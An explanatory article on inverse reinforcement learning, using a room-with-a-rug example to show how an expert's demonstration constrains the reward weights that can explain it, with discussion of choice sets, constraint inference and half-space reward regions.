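# What an expert's demonstration reveals about the expert's reward function

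## Background: rewards, trajectories and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, from what the agent does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest score. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given a record of its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, a record of its sensory inputs, and a model of its body and surroundings. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Russell and Andrew Ng published in 2000, treats the case of an agent whose behaviour is already optimal.

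Much of the interest in learning from demonstrations is practical, because reward functions can be hard to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A good driver trades off a safe following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function for driving has to assign a number to each of these. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive, they did not believe they could specify the numbers with any confidence. The goal may be easy to describe in words (they suggest "personal happiness"), but an engineer needs it as a function of lane position and speed. In practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Demonstrating the task is often easier, and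 it is how most people teach a young adult to drive.

Psychologists study the same inference in people and call it inverse planning. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) use both names and compare the problem to vision. Vision inverts computer graphics by working back from an image to a scene, much as an onlooker inverts planning by working back from actions to goals. Their opening example is a woman who pauses in the street, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand that nobody noticed. Both explanations fit what the onlooker saw, so the onlooker needs some assumption about how people choose, usually that they pick reasonably efficient means to their ends.

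### States, actions, policies and trajectories

A state describes the present situation, including everything relevant to what happens next. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a minimal set of variables that, together with all later control inputs, is enough to work out the future without knowing how the state came about. Which variables belong in it depends on the purpose. Position, orientation and velocity may be enough for software that steers a car through a city, but for a racing car the tyres and suspension matter too. An action is what the agent does in a state. A transition rule, which may involve chance, then determines the next state.

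Picture a floor divided into square cells, with a rug over some of them and a goal on the far side. The state is the cell where the walker stands, and an action is a step into a neighbouring cell. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions from a start to an end, in this case one whole walk across the floor. In symbols,

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T),

where s₀ is the starting state, a₀ the first action, and s_T the state in which the walk ends.

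A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state, including cells of the floor that the walker never visits. Where chance is involved, one policy can generate many trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probability of its first state and two factors for each step: the probability that the policy picks the action, and the probability that the action leads to the next state. Inferring the policy from a trajectory is harder, because one walk shows the policy only in the cells it passes through.

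A demonstration is a trajectory that an expert produces and a learner observes. The expert is usually a person but can be an existing control program. In most of the literature, the learner is an algorithm.

The reward function usually assigns a number to each action in each state, and the reward of a trajectory is the sum of the numbers along it. It can also score states alone, or whole trajectories at once. Many formulations add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ so that later rewards count for less. The rug example uses γ = 1 throughout, so every step counts equally. Because the expert seeks the highest total, a good plan can include a step that looks bad in isolation, such as a step away from the goal at the start of a detour.

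In reinforcement learning an engineer supplies the reward function, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) it represents what the expert values. IRL assumes that an expert, such as a driver, chooses roughly as someone maximising that function would, though the driver need not have explicit scores in mind.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

A learner can imitate an expert without inferring the expert's reward function. Behaviour cloning, the most direct kind of imitation, uses supervised learning to fit a policy to examples that each pair a state with the action the expert took there. A learner that does infer the reward first looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrations, and then plans the behaviour that scores best under it. Planning requires a model of how actions change the state, or enough trial and error to do without one.

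The two approaches behave differently in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has seen some of an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a certain junction, but it can fail at one the expert never visited. A learner that looks for the reward might instead infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can use that preference on streets that appear in no demonstration.

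How badly a clone does off the expert's path depends on how it chooses actions in states the demonstrations don't cover. Abbeel and Ng included in one of their experiments a program that repeated the expert's action in any state that appeared in the demonstrations and moved at random everywhere else. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines a cloned policy in the same way and illustrates how it can behave quite meaninglessly in a new environment. Moving at random is the extreme case, and a neural network trained on the same examples would at least base its actions on similar states. Even so, small errors add up, because each one can take the learner a little further from the states the expert visited, into states where its predictions are worse.

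A known remedy for this drift is DAGGER, a method that Gammelli and colleagues describe. The learner acts, the expert labels the states the learner reached with the action they would have taken, and the learner trains again on the enlarged list. This takes more of the expert's time. If the learner stays in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, there may be little reason to infer a reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares guarantees for the two approaches. With n demonstrations, deterministic transitions and a reward built from d features, the gap between the learner's distribution of trajectories and the expert's shrinks at a rate of order d/n under inverse reinforcement learning. Earlier work had established the same rate for behaviour cloning with a comparable class of policies. Both results assume that the chosen class of rewards or policies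 contains a good approximation to the expert.

The main reason to infer an expert's reward function, rather than copy the expert's behaviour, is that conditions may change after the demonstrations. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical situation, in which drivers give demonstrations on a closed test track and the car must then drive on city streets. In the room with the rug, suppose that the expert walks round the rug and someone later removes it. A clone of the expert still makes the detour because that is all it has learned, whereas a learner with the right reward function plans again and walks straight across. The learner's body may also differ from the expert's, and a policy that suits the expert may not suit a robot that moves differently.

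People seem to make this second kind of inference from infancy. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum review experiments in which infants between six and twelve months old watched simple shapes move towards a goal. When the surroundings changed, the infants expected the shape to take the most efficient path to the same goal rather than repeat its old movements. The three psychologists' earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), describes a computer model of this kind of reasoning. The model infers an agent's goal from its movements and uses the goal to predict what the agent will do in new situations.

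An inferred reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new environment. Abbeel and Ng call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but they present this as a presupposition of reinforcement learning and do not set out to test it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, says that a learned preference for safe roads can guide a trip to a new destination, provided that the preference is stable and not a by-product of one city's congestion or of faulty sensors. If an expert goes round the rug only because it is wet this morning, the demonstration is a poor guide for tomorrow, when the rug may be dry. Transfer is also made harder by reward ambiguity, which means that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well. These functions may favour the same behaviour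 in the old environment but different behaviour in the new one. This is why Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write only that a reward can "in principle" transfer where a cloned policy cannot.

### Linear rewards

A reward function that could assign any number to any situation can't be learned from a few demonstrations. In most work, the designer therefore lists the quantities that might matter, called features, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second might record whether it is in the middle lane.

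Write φ(s, a) for the list of feature values when the agent takes action a in state s, and w for the list of reward weights, one number for each feature. The reward of that single step is w · φ(s, a), which means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The weights are the same at every step, so when the learner sums over a trajectory it can take them outside the sum:

R(τ) = w · φ(τ), where φ(τ) = Σ φ(s, a) over all the steps of τ.

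The totals in φ(τ) are the trajectory's feature counts. The learner needs only these counts to score a trajectory, so two trajectories with equal feature counts receive equal rewards whatever the weights. When chance affects the trajectory, a policy's expected reward is the weights multiplied by its expected feature counts.

Using features can greatly reduce the number of values the learner has to find. In the experiment with the copying program, Abbeel and Ng used a 128 by 128 grid with 16,384 possible states. They divided it into 64 square regions and gave each region one feature, so the learner had to find only 64 numbers instead of 16,384. However, the learner can express only what the features record. If a driver slows down for ice and no feature registers ice, no set of weights will capture the reason. Abbeel and Ng show that in such cases the learner's shortfall against the expert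 grows at most in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss. This keeps the shortfall small if the features miss little, but the guarantee is weak for large omissions.

### Three routes past a rug

The room with the rug is about the smallest problem in which all of this has work to do. Three routes lead from the same start to the same goal. Route A goes round the rug, route B crosses it, and route C takes a longer way round. Two features matter, the number of rug cells that a route crosses and the number of steps that it takes. A step costs 1. A rug cell costs ρ, the rug penalty, on top of the step that it takes to enter it. The reward weights are therefore −ρ for rug cells and −1 for steps, and

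R(τ) = −ρ × (rug cells) − (steps).

Each step lowers the total reward by 1, so we can measure other penalties in steps. The expert's true ρ is 2.5, so avoiding one cell of rug is worth 2.5 extra steps to the expert.

| Route | Rug cells | Steps | Reward for any ρ | Reward at the expert's ρ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, round the rug | 0 | 6 | −6 | −6 |
| B, across the rug | 2 | 4 | −4 − 2ρ | −9 |
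| C, a longer way round | 0 | 8 | −8 | −8 |

Route B is the shortest but has the lowest reward for this expert. Its four steps contribute −4 and its two rug cells contribute −5, for a total of −9. Route A has the highest reward, −6, so the expert takes it. An expert who tossed a coin to choose between A and B would take five steps and cross one rug cell on average, for an expected reward of −7.5, halfway between −6 and −9.

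The maze experiments of Baker and colleagues used similar costs, with 1 for a step north, south, east or west and √2 for a diagonal step. The observer knew those costs and had to infer the agent's destination, whereas here the expert's destination is known and the observer has to infer a cost.

The learner can see the floor and count the cells and steps on each route. It knows that each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and it assumes that the expert could have chosen any of the three routes, which make up the choice set. It does not know ρ, so it cannot see the last column of the table. Its only evidence is one demonstration, in which the expert took route A. Even one observation can be informative. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reports that human observers can revise their view of what a person wants after watching a single action. What can the learner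 conclude about ρ from the expert's choice of A?

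## A demonstration as a choice among possible trajectories

The learner can infer something about ρ from the cells on route A only by comparing route A with the routes the expert could have taken instead. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) builds a general account of reward learning on this comparison. It treats many kinds of human behaviour, including demonstrations, spoken instructions and switching a robot off, as choices that approximately maximise reward.

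To interpret behaviour this way, the learner needs the person's choice set, written C, and a grounding function, written ψ, which maps each option in the set to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The grounding function is needed because a reward function scores trajectories, and many options, such as the instruction "avoid the rug", are not trajectories. Jeon and colleagues map this instruction to a uniform distribution over all the trajectories that reach the goal without entering a rug cell. In our room those are routes A and C, so the instruction has an expected reward of −7, the average of −6 and −8. A demonstration is already a trajectory, so ψ maps it to itself.

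The remaining ingredient is an assumption about how people choose. Jeon and colleagues assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. As β goes to infinity, only the options with the highest reward in the set keep any appreciable probability. A learner that sees such a person choose c* can therefore conclude that

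r(ψ(c*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every option c in C.

For a demonstrated trajectory τ_D this becomes

R(τ_D) ≥ R(τ) for every trajectory τ in the choice set.

With linear rewards, the same condition is w · (φ(τ_D) − φ(τ)) ≥ 0. Each alternative trajectory τ gives one linear inequality on the reward weights w, which can rule out some values of w.

The rug example has two alternatives to the demonstrated route. Preferring A to C requires −6 ≥ −8, which holds whatever ρ is. Preferring A to B requires −6 ≥ −4 − 2ρ, which simplifies to ρ ≥ 1. The expert took two extra steps to avoid two rug cells, so the rug penalty per cell must be at least as large as the penalty for one step. The true value of 2.5 satisfies this condition, but so do 1.1 and 50.

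### Explicit and implicit choice sets

When a person picks the better of two trajectories, the choice set is explicit. It contains only those two trajectories, and the learner obtains a single inequality. If the expert picks route A over route C, the learner finds out nothing about the rug, because route B was not an option.

Switching a robot off is also an implicit choice between pressing the button and leaving the robot alone. Jeon and colleagues treat leaving it alone as choosing the trajectory the robot was about to complete, and switching it off as choosing the same trajectory until the button press, followed by standing still for the remaining time. Suppose a robot sets out on route B and the expert switches it off at the edge of the rug. The learner can infer that the expert would rather have the robot stand idle, short of the goal, than cross the rug. It can't infer how the expert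 ranks route A against standing idle, because route A was not an option.

Jeon and colleagues take the choice set for a demonstration to be every trajectory that the expert could have demonstrated. This set is implicit, and in most environments nobody could write it out or show it to the expert, so the method relies on the expert having searched it. One demonstration can then yield a very large number of inequalities. Jeon and colleagues point out that the learner never observes the set and may get it wrong.

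Even with the right choice set, a demonstration gives no information about a feature whose count is the same for every option. The two counts cancel in φ(τ_D) − φ(τ), so the weight on that feature drops out of the inequality. All three routes past the rug end at the goal, so the choice of A reveals nothing about how much the expert wants to get there. If the expert could also stay at the start for zero reward, and reaching the goal earned a reward g, then choosing A over staying would imply g − 6 ≥ 0. Reaching the goal would have to be worth at least six steps to the expert.

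Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a goal and a rug. Their reward function has one weight for going on the rug, one for getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal. A comparison between two trajectories that both end at the goal rules out reward functions that favour the rug, but does not constrain the weight on the goal. A demonstration constrains all three weights, because some alternatives miss the goal and others graze the rug.

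With an explicit set, the learner knows which options a person had, but the person may still have overlooked a difference between them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies this problem in the pairwise comparisons that developers use to train language models. If raters split almost evenly between two answers, the standard model assigns them about equal rewards, even though one may be much better in a way that few raters noticed. Xing's model multiplies the difference in reward by the attention the rater gives it, so a large difference that is hard to see can produce the same choices as a small, obvious one. Xing proves that, without further assumptions, the learner cannot distinguish the two cases from choices alone, however many it collects.

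### When the learner assumes the wrong choice set

The conclusion that ρ ≥ 1 follows only if the expert could take route B and knew it. The expert might have been pushing a trolley that can't get over the edge of the rug, or might not have known about a gap behind a sofa that seemed to block the way across. In both cases the expert chose between A and C, and the only inequality left is −6 ≥ −8. This doesn't constrain ρ, so the expert might dislike the rug, not care about it, or even enjoy walking on it. A learner that assumes all three routes were open will still infer that the expert dislikes the rug. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes the general problem that when a model leaves out part of the situation, the inferred reward can reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences.

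Economists face the same difficulty when they infer preferences from purchases. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feasible set, which contains everything on the market, from the choice set, which contains only what a particular buyer considered. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen product only over the others in the buyer's choice set, so it reveals no preference if the buyer considered just one product. Because researchers rarely know which products a buyer considered, Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each choice set has some minimum size.

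Under that assumption, the learner learns nothing about the rug from this demonstration. If the learner knows only that the expert considered at least two of the three routes, the chosen route must be the best or second best of the three. The expert chose route A, which always beats route C, so it is in the top two for every value of ρ and the learner can't rule any value out. If the expert had walked across the rug, the same learner could have ruled out any ρ above 2, because B would then be the worst of the three. Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to the deductibles that households chose for car collision insurance. For more than three in four households, the choice could be explained only by a limited choice set. This result depends on their model of how people weigh risks, but it suggests that the usual assumption that people consider every option can fail for most of a population.

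Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examined what happens when a robot learning rewards is wrong about which options a person considered. In their opening example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger pack infers a taste for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

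Freedman and colleagues classify the mistakes by whether the best option overall, under the person's true reward function, was available to the person (classes beginning with A) or existed only in the robot's assumed set (classes beginning with B). They also classify them by how the assumed set relates to the real one. There is no class B1, because a robot whose set is too small can't include an option that the person lacked. The classification leaves out cases in which the person picks something outside the robot's set, because the robot would detect those immediately and could fall back on some safe behaviour.

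To measure the effect of assuming the wrong choice set, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person and a robot in four grids of 20 by 20 cells. Some cells contained lava, and one corner was the goal. The robot knew the reward for reaching the goal but had to infer the weights on lava and on each time step. For each class and grid, they drew six random pairs of choice sets. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in the true set, and the robot updated its beliefs using the wrong set. Regret is the reward lost by acting on an inferred reward function, as measured by the true one. They compared the robot's regret with that of a robot that knew the correct choice set, so a negative number means that the mistake helped.

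| Class | Was the best option open to the person? | The robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Lacks some real options, includes some false ones | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Lacks some real options, includes some false ones | 2.059 |

The optimality inequality helps to explain the gap between the A and B classes. In the A classes, the person picks the best option in either set, so every inequality the robot derives is true, even if the robot wasn't justified in deriving it. In the B classes, the robot believes that the person rejected the best option, and at least one of its inequalities is false. The example of the expert with the trolley can belong to either group, depending on the true ρ. If ρ is 2.5, then A is the best route and the mistake belongs to class A2.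 The learner's conclusion that ρ ≥ 1 is unjustified but correct. If the expert doesn't mind rugs at all, then B is the best route and the mistake belongs to class B2. The learner will then go round the rug, taking two extra steps each time for no benefit.

Class B3 is the most dangerous because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose the expert overlooks route A, considers only B and C, and takes C to avoid the rug. The learner treats this as a choice between A and C. Both avoid the rug and C is longer, so a learner that did not already know the penalty for each step would conclude that the expert prefers longer routes. In one simulated case, the robot inferred in the same way that the person wanted to spend more time in lava. The highest regret in class B3 was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. These extreme cases account for much of the average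 regret, and the median was zero in every class.

Freedman and colleagues also measured how confident the robot became. Robots tended to be overconfident in classes A1 and A3 and underconfident in A2 and B2. The result for A1 and A2 is surprising because a smaller choice set gives the robot fewer inequalities, so we might expect it to be less certain.

The regrets for A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. Expected regret is therefore zero whenever each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. Real mistakes may not be balanced this way. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only demonstrations that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "end". The robot also considered a trajectory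 that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, and this extra option produced a regret of 0.666.

Their tentative advice is to assume a choice set that is too large, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The advice seems reasonable for avoiding disasters, although it is based on small grids and mostly random choice sets. A learner that follows it will also sometimes infer that the expert dislikes something the expert was unable to do, as with the trolley.

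### Inferring a ban from missing trajectories

The inequality −6 ≥ −4 − 2ρ connects the reward function to the choice set, so a learner that knows one can infer the other. Suppose the learner knows that the expert cares only about steps, so ρ = 0. Route B then has a reward of −4, and route A has a reward of −6. A rational expert who was free to take B would have taken it, so the expert must not have been free to cross the rug.

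Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) apply this reasoning to robots in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Their program is given the cost function and samples trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstrated one. It treats each of these as unsafe, so each must contain at least one unsafe state, but that trajectory alone doesn't determine which one. The program therefore searches for a set of unsafe states consistent with all the safe and unsafe trajectories.

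Several bans can usually explain the same demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) offers a way to rank them, assuming a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known reward function. A ban removes trajectories from the choice set and raises the probability of each remaining trajectory by the same factor. The best ban removes the most probability without removing any trajectory the expert demonstrated.

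In the rug example with ρ = 0 and β = 1, the learner would give route B a probability of 87%, A 12% and C 2% (rounded). Banning the rug raises the probability of A to 88%, while banning only the cells unique to route C leaves it at 12%, so the rug ban is clearly the better explanation for a demonstration of A.

Banning both raises the probability of A to 100%. With no limit on bans, the learner would always score best by banning everything the expert did not do. To limit this, Scobee and Sastry add one ban at a time, each on a single state, action or feature, and stop when the next ban would improve the fit by less than a threshold. They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted distribution is from the observed one. Banning the rug reduces this divergence by 2.02, and then banning the long way round reduces it by another 0.13. The threshold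 that worked best in their experiments was 0.1, so with only one demonstration their program would ban the long way as well. Their tests also produced more false bans when demonstrations were few or the threshold was low.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated 9 by 9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It recovered most of the bans but missed one on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so an efficient walker would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. A ban affects the demonstrations only if it rules out something the expert would otherwise have done. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The program learned the ordinary reward from walks across the empty floor, then correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also inferred three bans that didn't exist. The method requires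 that no demonstration breaks a ban, which is a strict condition for human data.

More varied demonstrations can reduce the number of false bans. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen, where nobody should break a plate whether they are making a sandwich or clearing the table. Its method looks for one ban that fits several tasks with different known rewards. The expert may avoid an action in one task but take it in another, which shows that the action isn't banned. Recovering the ban exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition that requires a distinct expert policy for every pair of state and action, and the ban must reduce the reward the expert can earn in each case. For a floor of 100 cells with four possible moves, that means 400 policies. They regard exact recovery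 as the wrong target for realistic problems, and aim instead for a learner that performs at least as well as the expert and is nearly as safe.

The learner can also choose which demonstrations to request. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a program that keeps a probabilistic map of where the forbidden region might be. It finds the point on the likely boundary where it is most uncertain, then chooses a start and a goal so that the lowest-cost safe path between them should press against the boundary there. In the rug example, it would ask the expert to walk between two points on either side of a doubtful edge of the rug. After learning from simulated quadcopter flights, the program correctly classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.2% for a version that chose its starts and goals at random.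 On three tasks with a simpler simulated vehicle, it scored between 99.6% and 100%, while the random version scored between 94.9% and 99.1%. The program takes the expert's cost function as given, so it would also record a strong dislike as a ban.

### Telling "not allowed" from "not wanted"

In the original room, the learner should take route A whether the expert dislikes the rug or has to stay off it. The distinction matters when the trade-off changes, as an example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows. A shortest path through a certain state earns 10, another path earns 9, and the expert always takes the second. Either a ban on the state or a penalty of 1.5 for entering it would explain this choice. If the second path earned only 8, a learner that inferred the ban would still take it, but a learner that inferred the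 penalty would go through the state for a total of 8.5.

The same change can test the expert. Suppose someone moves the furniture so that every way round the rug takes at least ten steps. An expert with a rug penalty of 2.5 will now cross, for a reward of −9. If the expert crosses, the learner knows the rug was not off limits, at least on that day. If the expert still goes round in ten steps, the learner can conclude only that there is a ban or that ρ is at least 3. A detour of 24 steps would raise this minimum to 10, but a large enough penalty can explain any detour. Some researchers accept this and include the ban in the reward function as a penalty. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares that approach with inferring the ban separately and finds a trade-off between simpler computation and good behaviour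 in new environments.

Repeated choices by the same person can help if the available options vary. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, show that a long enough record of each person's choices can reveal both the choice sets and the preferences. A shorter record can be enough if only a few choice sets are possible. They found in data on breakfast cereal purchases that ignoring the unobserved choice sets can bias the estimated preferences. Such methods need additional assumptions, and *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) notes that earlier work has typically restricted preferences, the options people consider or the variation in the data.

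It may be easier to make the choice set explicit. The learner can show the expert routes A and B, explain that both are open, and ask which is better. This could help even when the expert has false beliefs about what is possible. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two people who want a robot to reach the same goal, but only one believes the robot can move through walls. Each compares pairs of unfinished trajectories, judging them by the reward so far plus the reward that person expects to follow. By modelling those expectations separately from the reward function, the learner recovered the same reward function from both people.

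## Which reward functions a demonstration rules out

In the rug example so far, the learner knew that each step reduces the expert's reward by 1 and had to infer only the rug penalty. Now suppose it knows neither the weight on rug cells, w_rug, nor the weight on steps, w_step, and that each can take any value, positive or negative. Every possible reward function is then a point on a plane, with w_rug on the horizontal axis and w_step on the vertical axis. The expert's reward function is the point (−2.5, −1).

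Each route the expert rejected divides this plane along a straight line through the origin. The inequality w · (φ(τ_D) − φ(τ)) ≥ 0 holds on one side of the line and fails on the other. With three weights the boundary through the origin is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent. The permitted side is a half-space, so the inequality is called a half-space constraint. The points that satisfy every constraint form a cone, which means that every positive multiple of a point in the region is also in the region. This cone is the feasible reward region, the set of all reward functions still compatible with the evidence.

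### The wedge left by route A

Listing rug cells first and steps second, the feature counts are (0, 6) for route A, (2, 4) for route B and (0, 8) for route C. The expert's choice of A gives two constraints:

- A against B: the difference in counts is (−2, 2), so −2w_rug + 2w_step ≥ 0, or w_rug ≤ w_step.
- A against C: the difference is (0, −2), so −2w_step ≥ 0, or w_step ≤ 0.

Together they require w_rug ≤ w_step ≤ 0. On the plane, this is a 45-degree wedge between the negative horizontal axis and the diagonal where both weights are equal and negative, so it contains one eighth of all directions. Comparing A with B alone would leave half of them. The comparison with C added nothing when the learner already knew that steps reduce the reward, but now it is the only evidence that they do.

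| Weights (rug, step) | What the expert would value | Best route | Comparison that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.5, −1) | Minds a rug cell as much as 2.5 steps | A | None |
| (−50, −1) | Minds a rug cell as much as 50 steps | A | None |
| (−0.5, −1) | Minds a rug cell half as much as a step | B | A against B |
| (0, −1) | Minds only steps | B | A against B |
| (−1, 1) | Dislikes the rug and enjoys walking | C | A against C |
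| (3, 1) | Enjoys both, the rug more | B | Both |

The demonstration therefore rules out any reward function that rewards steps or gives a rug cell a smaller penalty than a step. Every rug penalty ρ of at least 1 is consistent with the demonstration. As ρ rises, the direction of the weights turns towards the horizontal axis, where the reward function penalises only rug cells. Route A has no rug cells, so raising ρ never makes it less attractive, and no comparison with A can set an upper limit on ρ.

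To find an upper limit on ρ, the learner has to see the expert cross some rug to save steps. Suppose the expert crosses the rug in four steps in the rearranged room, where the shortest way round takes ten. Then 2w_rug + 4w_step ≥ 10w_step, so w_rug ≥ 3w_step, or ρ ≤ 3. The two demonstrations together leave a wedge of about 27 degrees, with ρ between 1 and 3. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses the same method with a delivery robot that teaches a person its preferences. The robot first takes two extra actions to avoid some mud, which shows that mud carries a penalty. It then drives through mud where avoiding it would take four extra actions, which limits how large the penalty can be.

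How much the learner can infer depends on which route the expert takes. A demonstration of B would have left 162 degrees of the circle, and a demonstration of C 153. Route A is the most informative because it is the best route for the narrowest range of preferences.

### Adding a weight for the goal

Jeon and colleagues use a small grid where the reward function has three weights, for the rug, the dirt and the goal, so the same geometry applies in three dimensions. Their diagram marks the reward functions that remain possible after each kind of feedback.

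The demonstration in the diagram goes round the rug to the goal, and comparing it with different alternative routes rules out different reward functions. Routes across the rug rule out reward functions that favour going on it. Routes that never reach the goal rule out those that penalise reaching it. Routes that just graze the edge of the rug rule out those that favour getting it dirty, presumably because such a route dirties the rug but spends little time on it. If each alternative differed from the demonstration in only one feature, the three boundary planes would meet at right angles and leave one eighth of the space of reward functions.

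Comparing two routes that both reach the goal rules out only the half of the space that favours the rug. The goal counts cancel, so the boundary plane contains the goal axis, and changing the goal weight never moves a point across the plane.

In the rug room, an alternative that misses the goal can rule out many more reward functions. If we add a third weight, w_goal, for reaching the goal, the wedge extends without limit both ways along the new axis, because routes A, B and C all reach the goal. It still takes up 12.5% of all directions. If the expert can also stay at the start for zero reward, choosing A adds the constraint 6w_step + w_goal ≥ 0, and the feasible region shrinks to about 1.2% of all directions.

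*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) gives an example with the same structure. A delivery robot has weights of 26 for delivering the package, −3 for entering mud and −1 for each action. In one demonstration it takes ten actions, two of them to get round some mud. A learner that knows the action weight can infer that the delivery weight is at least 10 and the mud weight is −2 or lower. Both bounds are correct, but the first is far below the true value of 26, because this demonstration did not require the much longer journey that a weight of 26 would have justified.

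### From a demonstration to a whole policy

A demonstration covers only the states the expert passed through. To find out how much more a full policy would reveal, Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the behavioural equivalence class of a policy π, which is the set of reward weights under which π is optimal. A result that Ng and Russell proved in 2000 expresses it as an intersection of half-spaces:

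Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. The behavioral equivalence class of a policy π is the set of weights for which π is optimal: BEC(π) = { w : w · (μ_π(s, a) − μ_π(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every state s, every optimal action a in s, and every action b }. Here μ_π(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of features from taking action a in state s and then following π.

Here μ_π(s, a) is the expected discounted feature counts from taking action a in state s and then following π. Each inequality therefore compares following π with deviating from it for one action. For a set of demonstrations, Brown and Niekum keep only the inequalities for states and actions that appear in the demonstrations. Removing inequalities never shrinks the region, so the class for the demonstrations always contains the class for the policy.

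The rug room illustrates what the extra inequalities add. Suppose that route B's first step lands on the rug, and that from there the expert can only carry on or step back to the start. Carrying on takes three more steps and one more rug cell, for a reward of −3 − ρ. Going back and then taking route A takes seven steps, for a reward of −7. An expert with ρ = 2.5 would carry on, and that choice implies that ρ is at most 4. Adding the choice in this one state would narrow the wedge from 45 degrees to 31, but a demonstration of route A never visits that state.

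Brown and Niekum's own example is a grid of two rows and three columns. The top left cell is the end, the top middle cell is grey, and the others are white. The policy avoids the grey cell even from the top right, where this means going all the way round through the bottom row. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worthwhile only if

(1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) × w_white ≥ w_grey, or 2.539 × w_white ≥ w_grey.

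The policy also requires w_white ≤ 0, because otherwise the agent would do better to stay in the white cells and never finish. The penalty for a grey cell must therefore be at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one, which leaves a 21.5-degree wedge of possible weights. One demonstration from a different starting cell shows only that grey is no better than white and that neither has a positive reward. It leaves a 45-degree wedge, the same as route A does in the rug room, and allows the two penalties to be equal. A single demonstration from the top right would have narrowed the weights as much as the full policy does.

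Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extend the definition to any feedback that amounts to preferring one trajectory over another. They note that when demonstrations from an optimal policy visit every state, the resulting class is the same as the policy's own. Visiting every state is sufficient but not always necessary. In the six-cell grid, the demonstration from the top right never enters the grey cell, but it still gives the full class because it passes through the state where the expert's choice reveals the most about the reward function.

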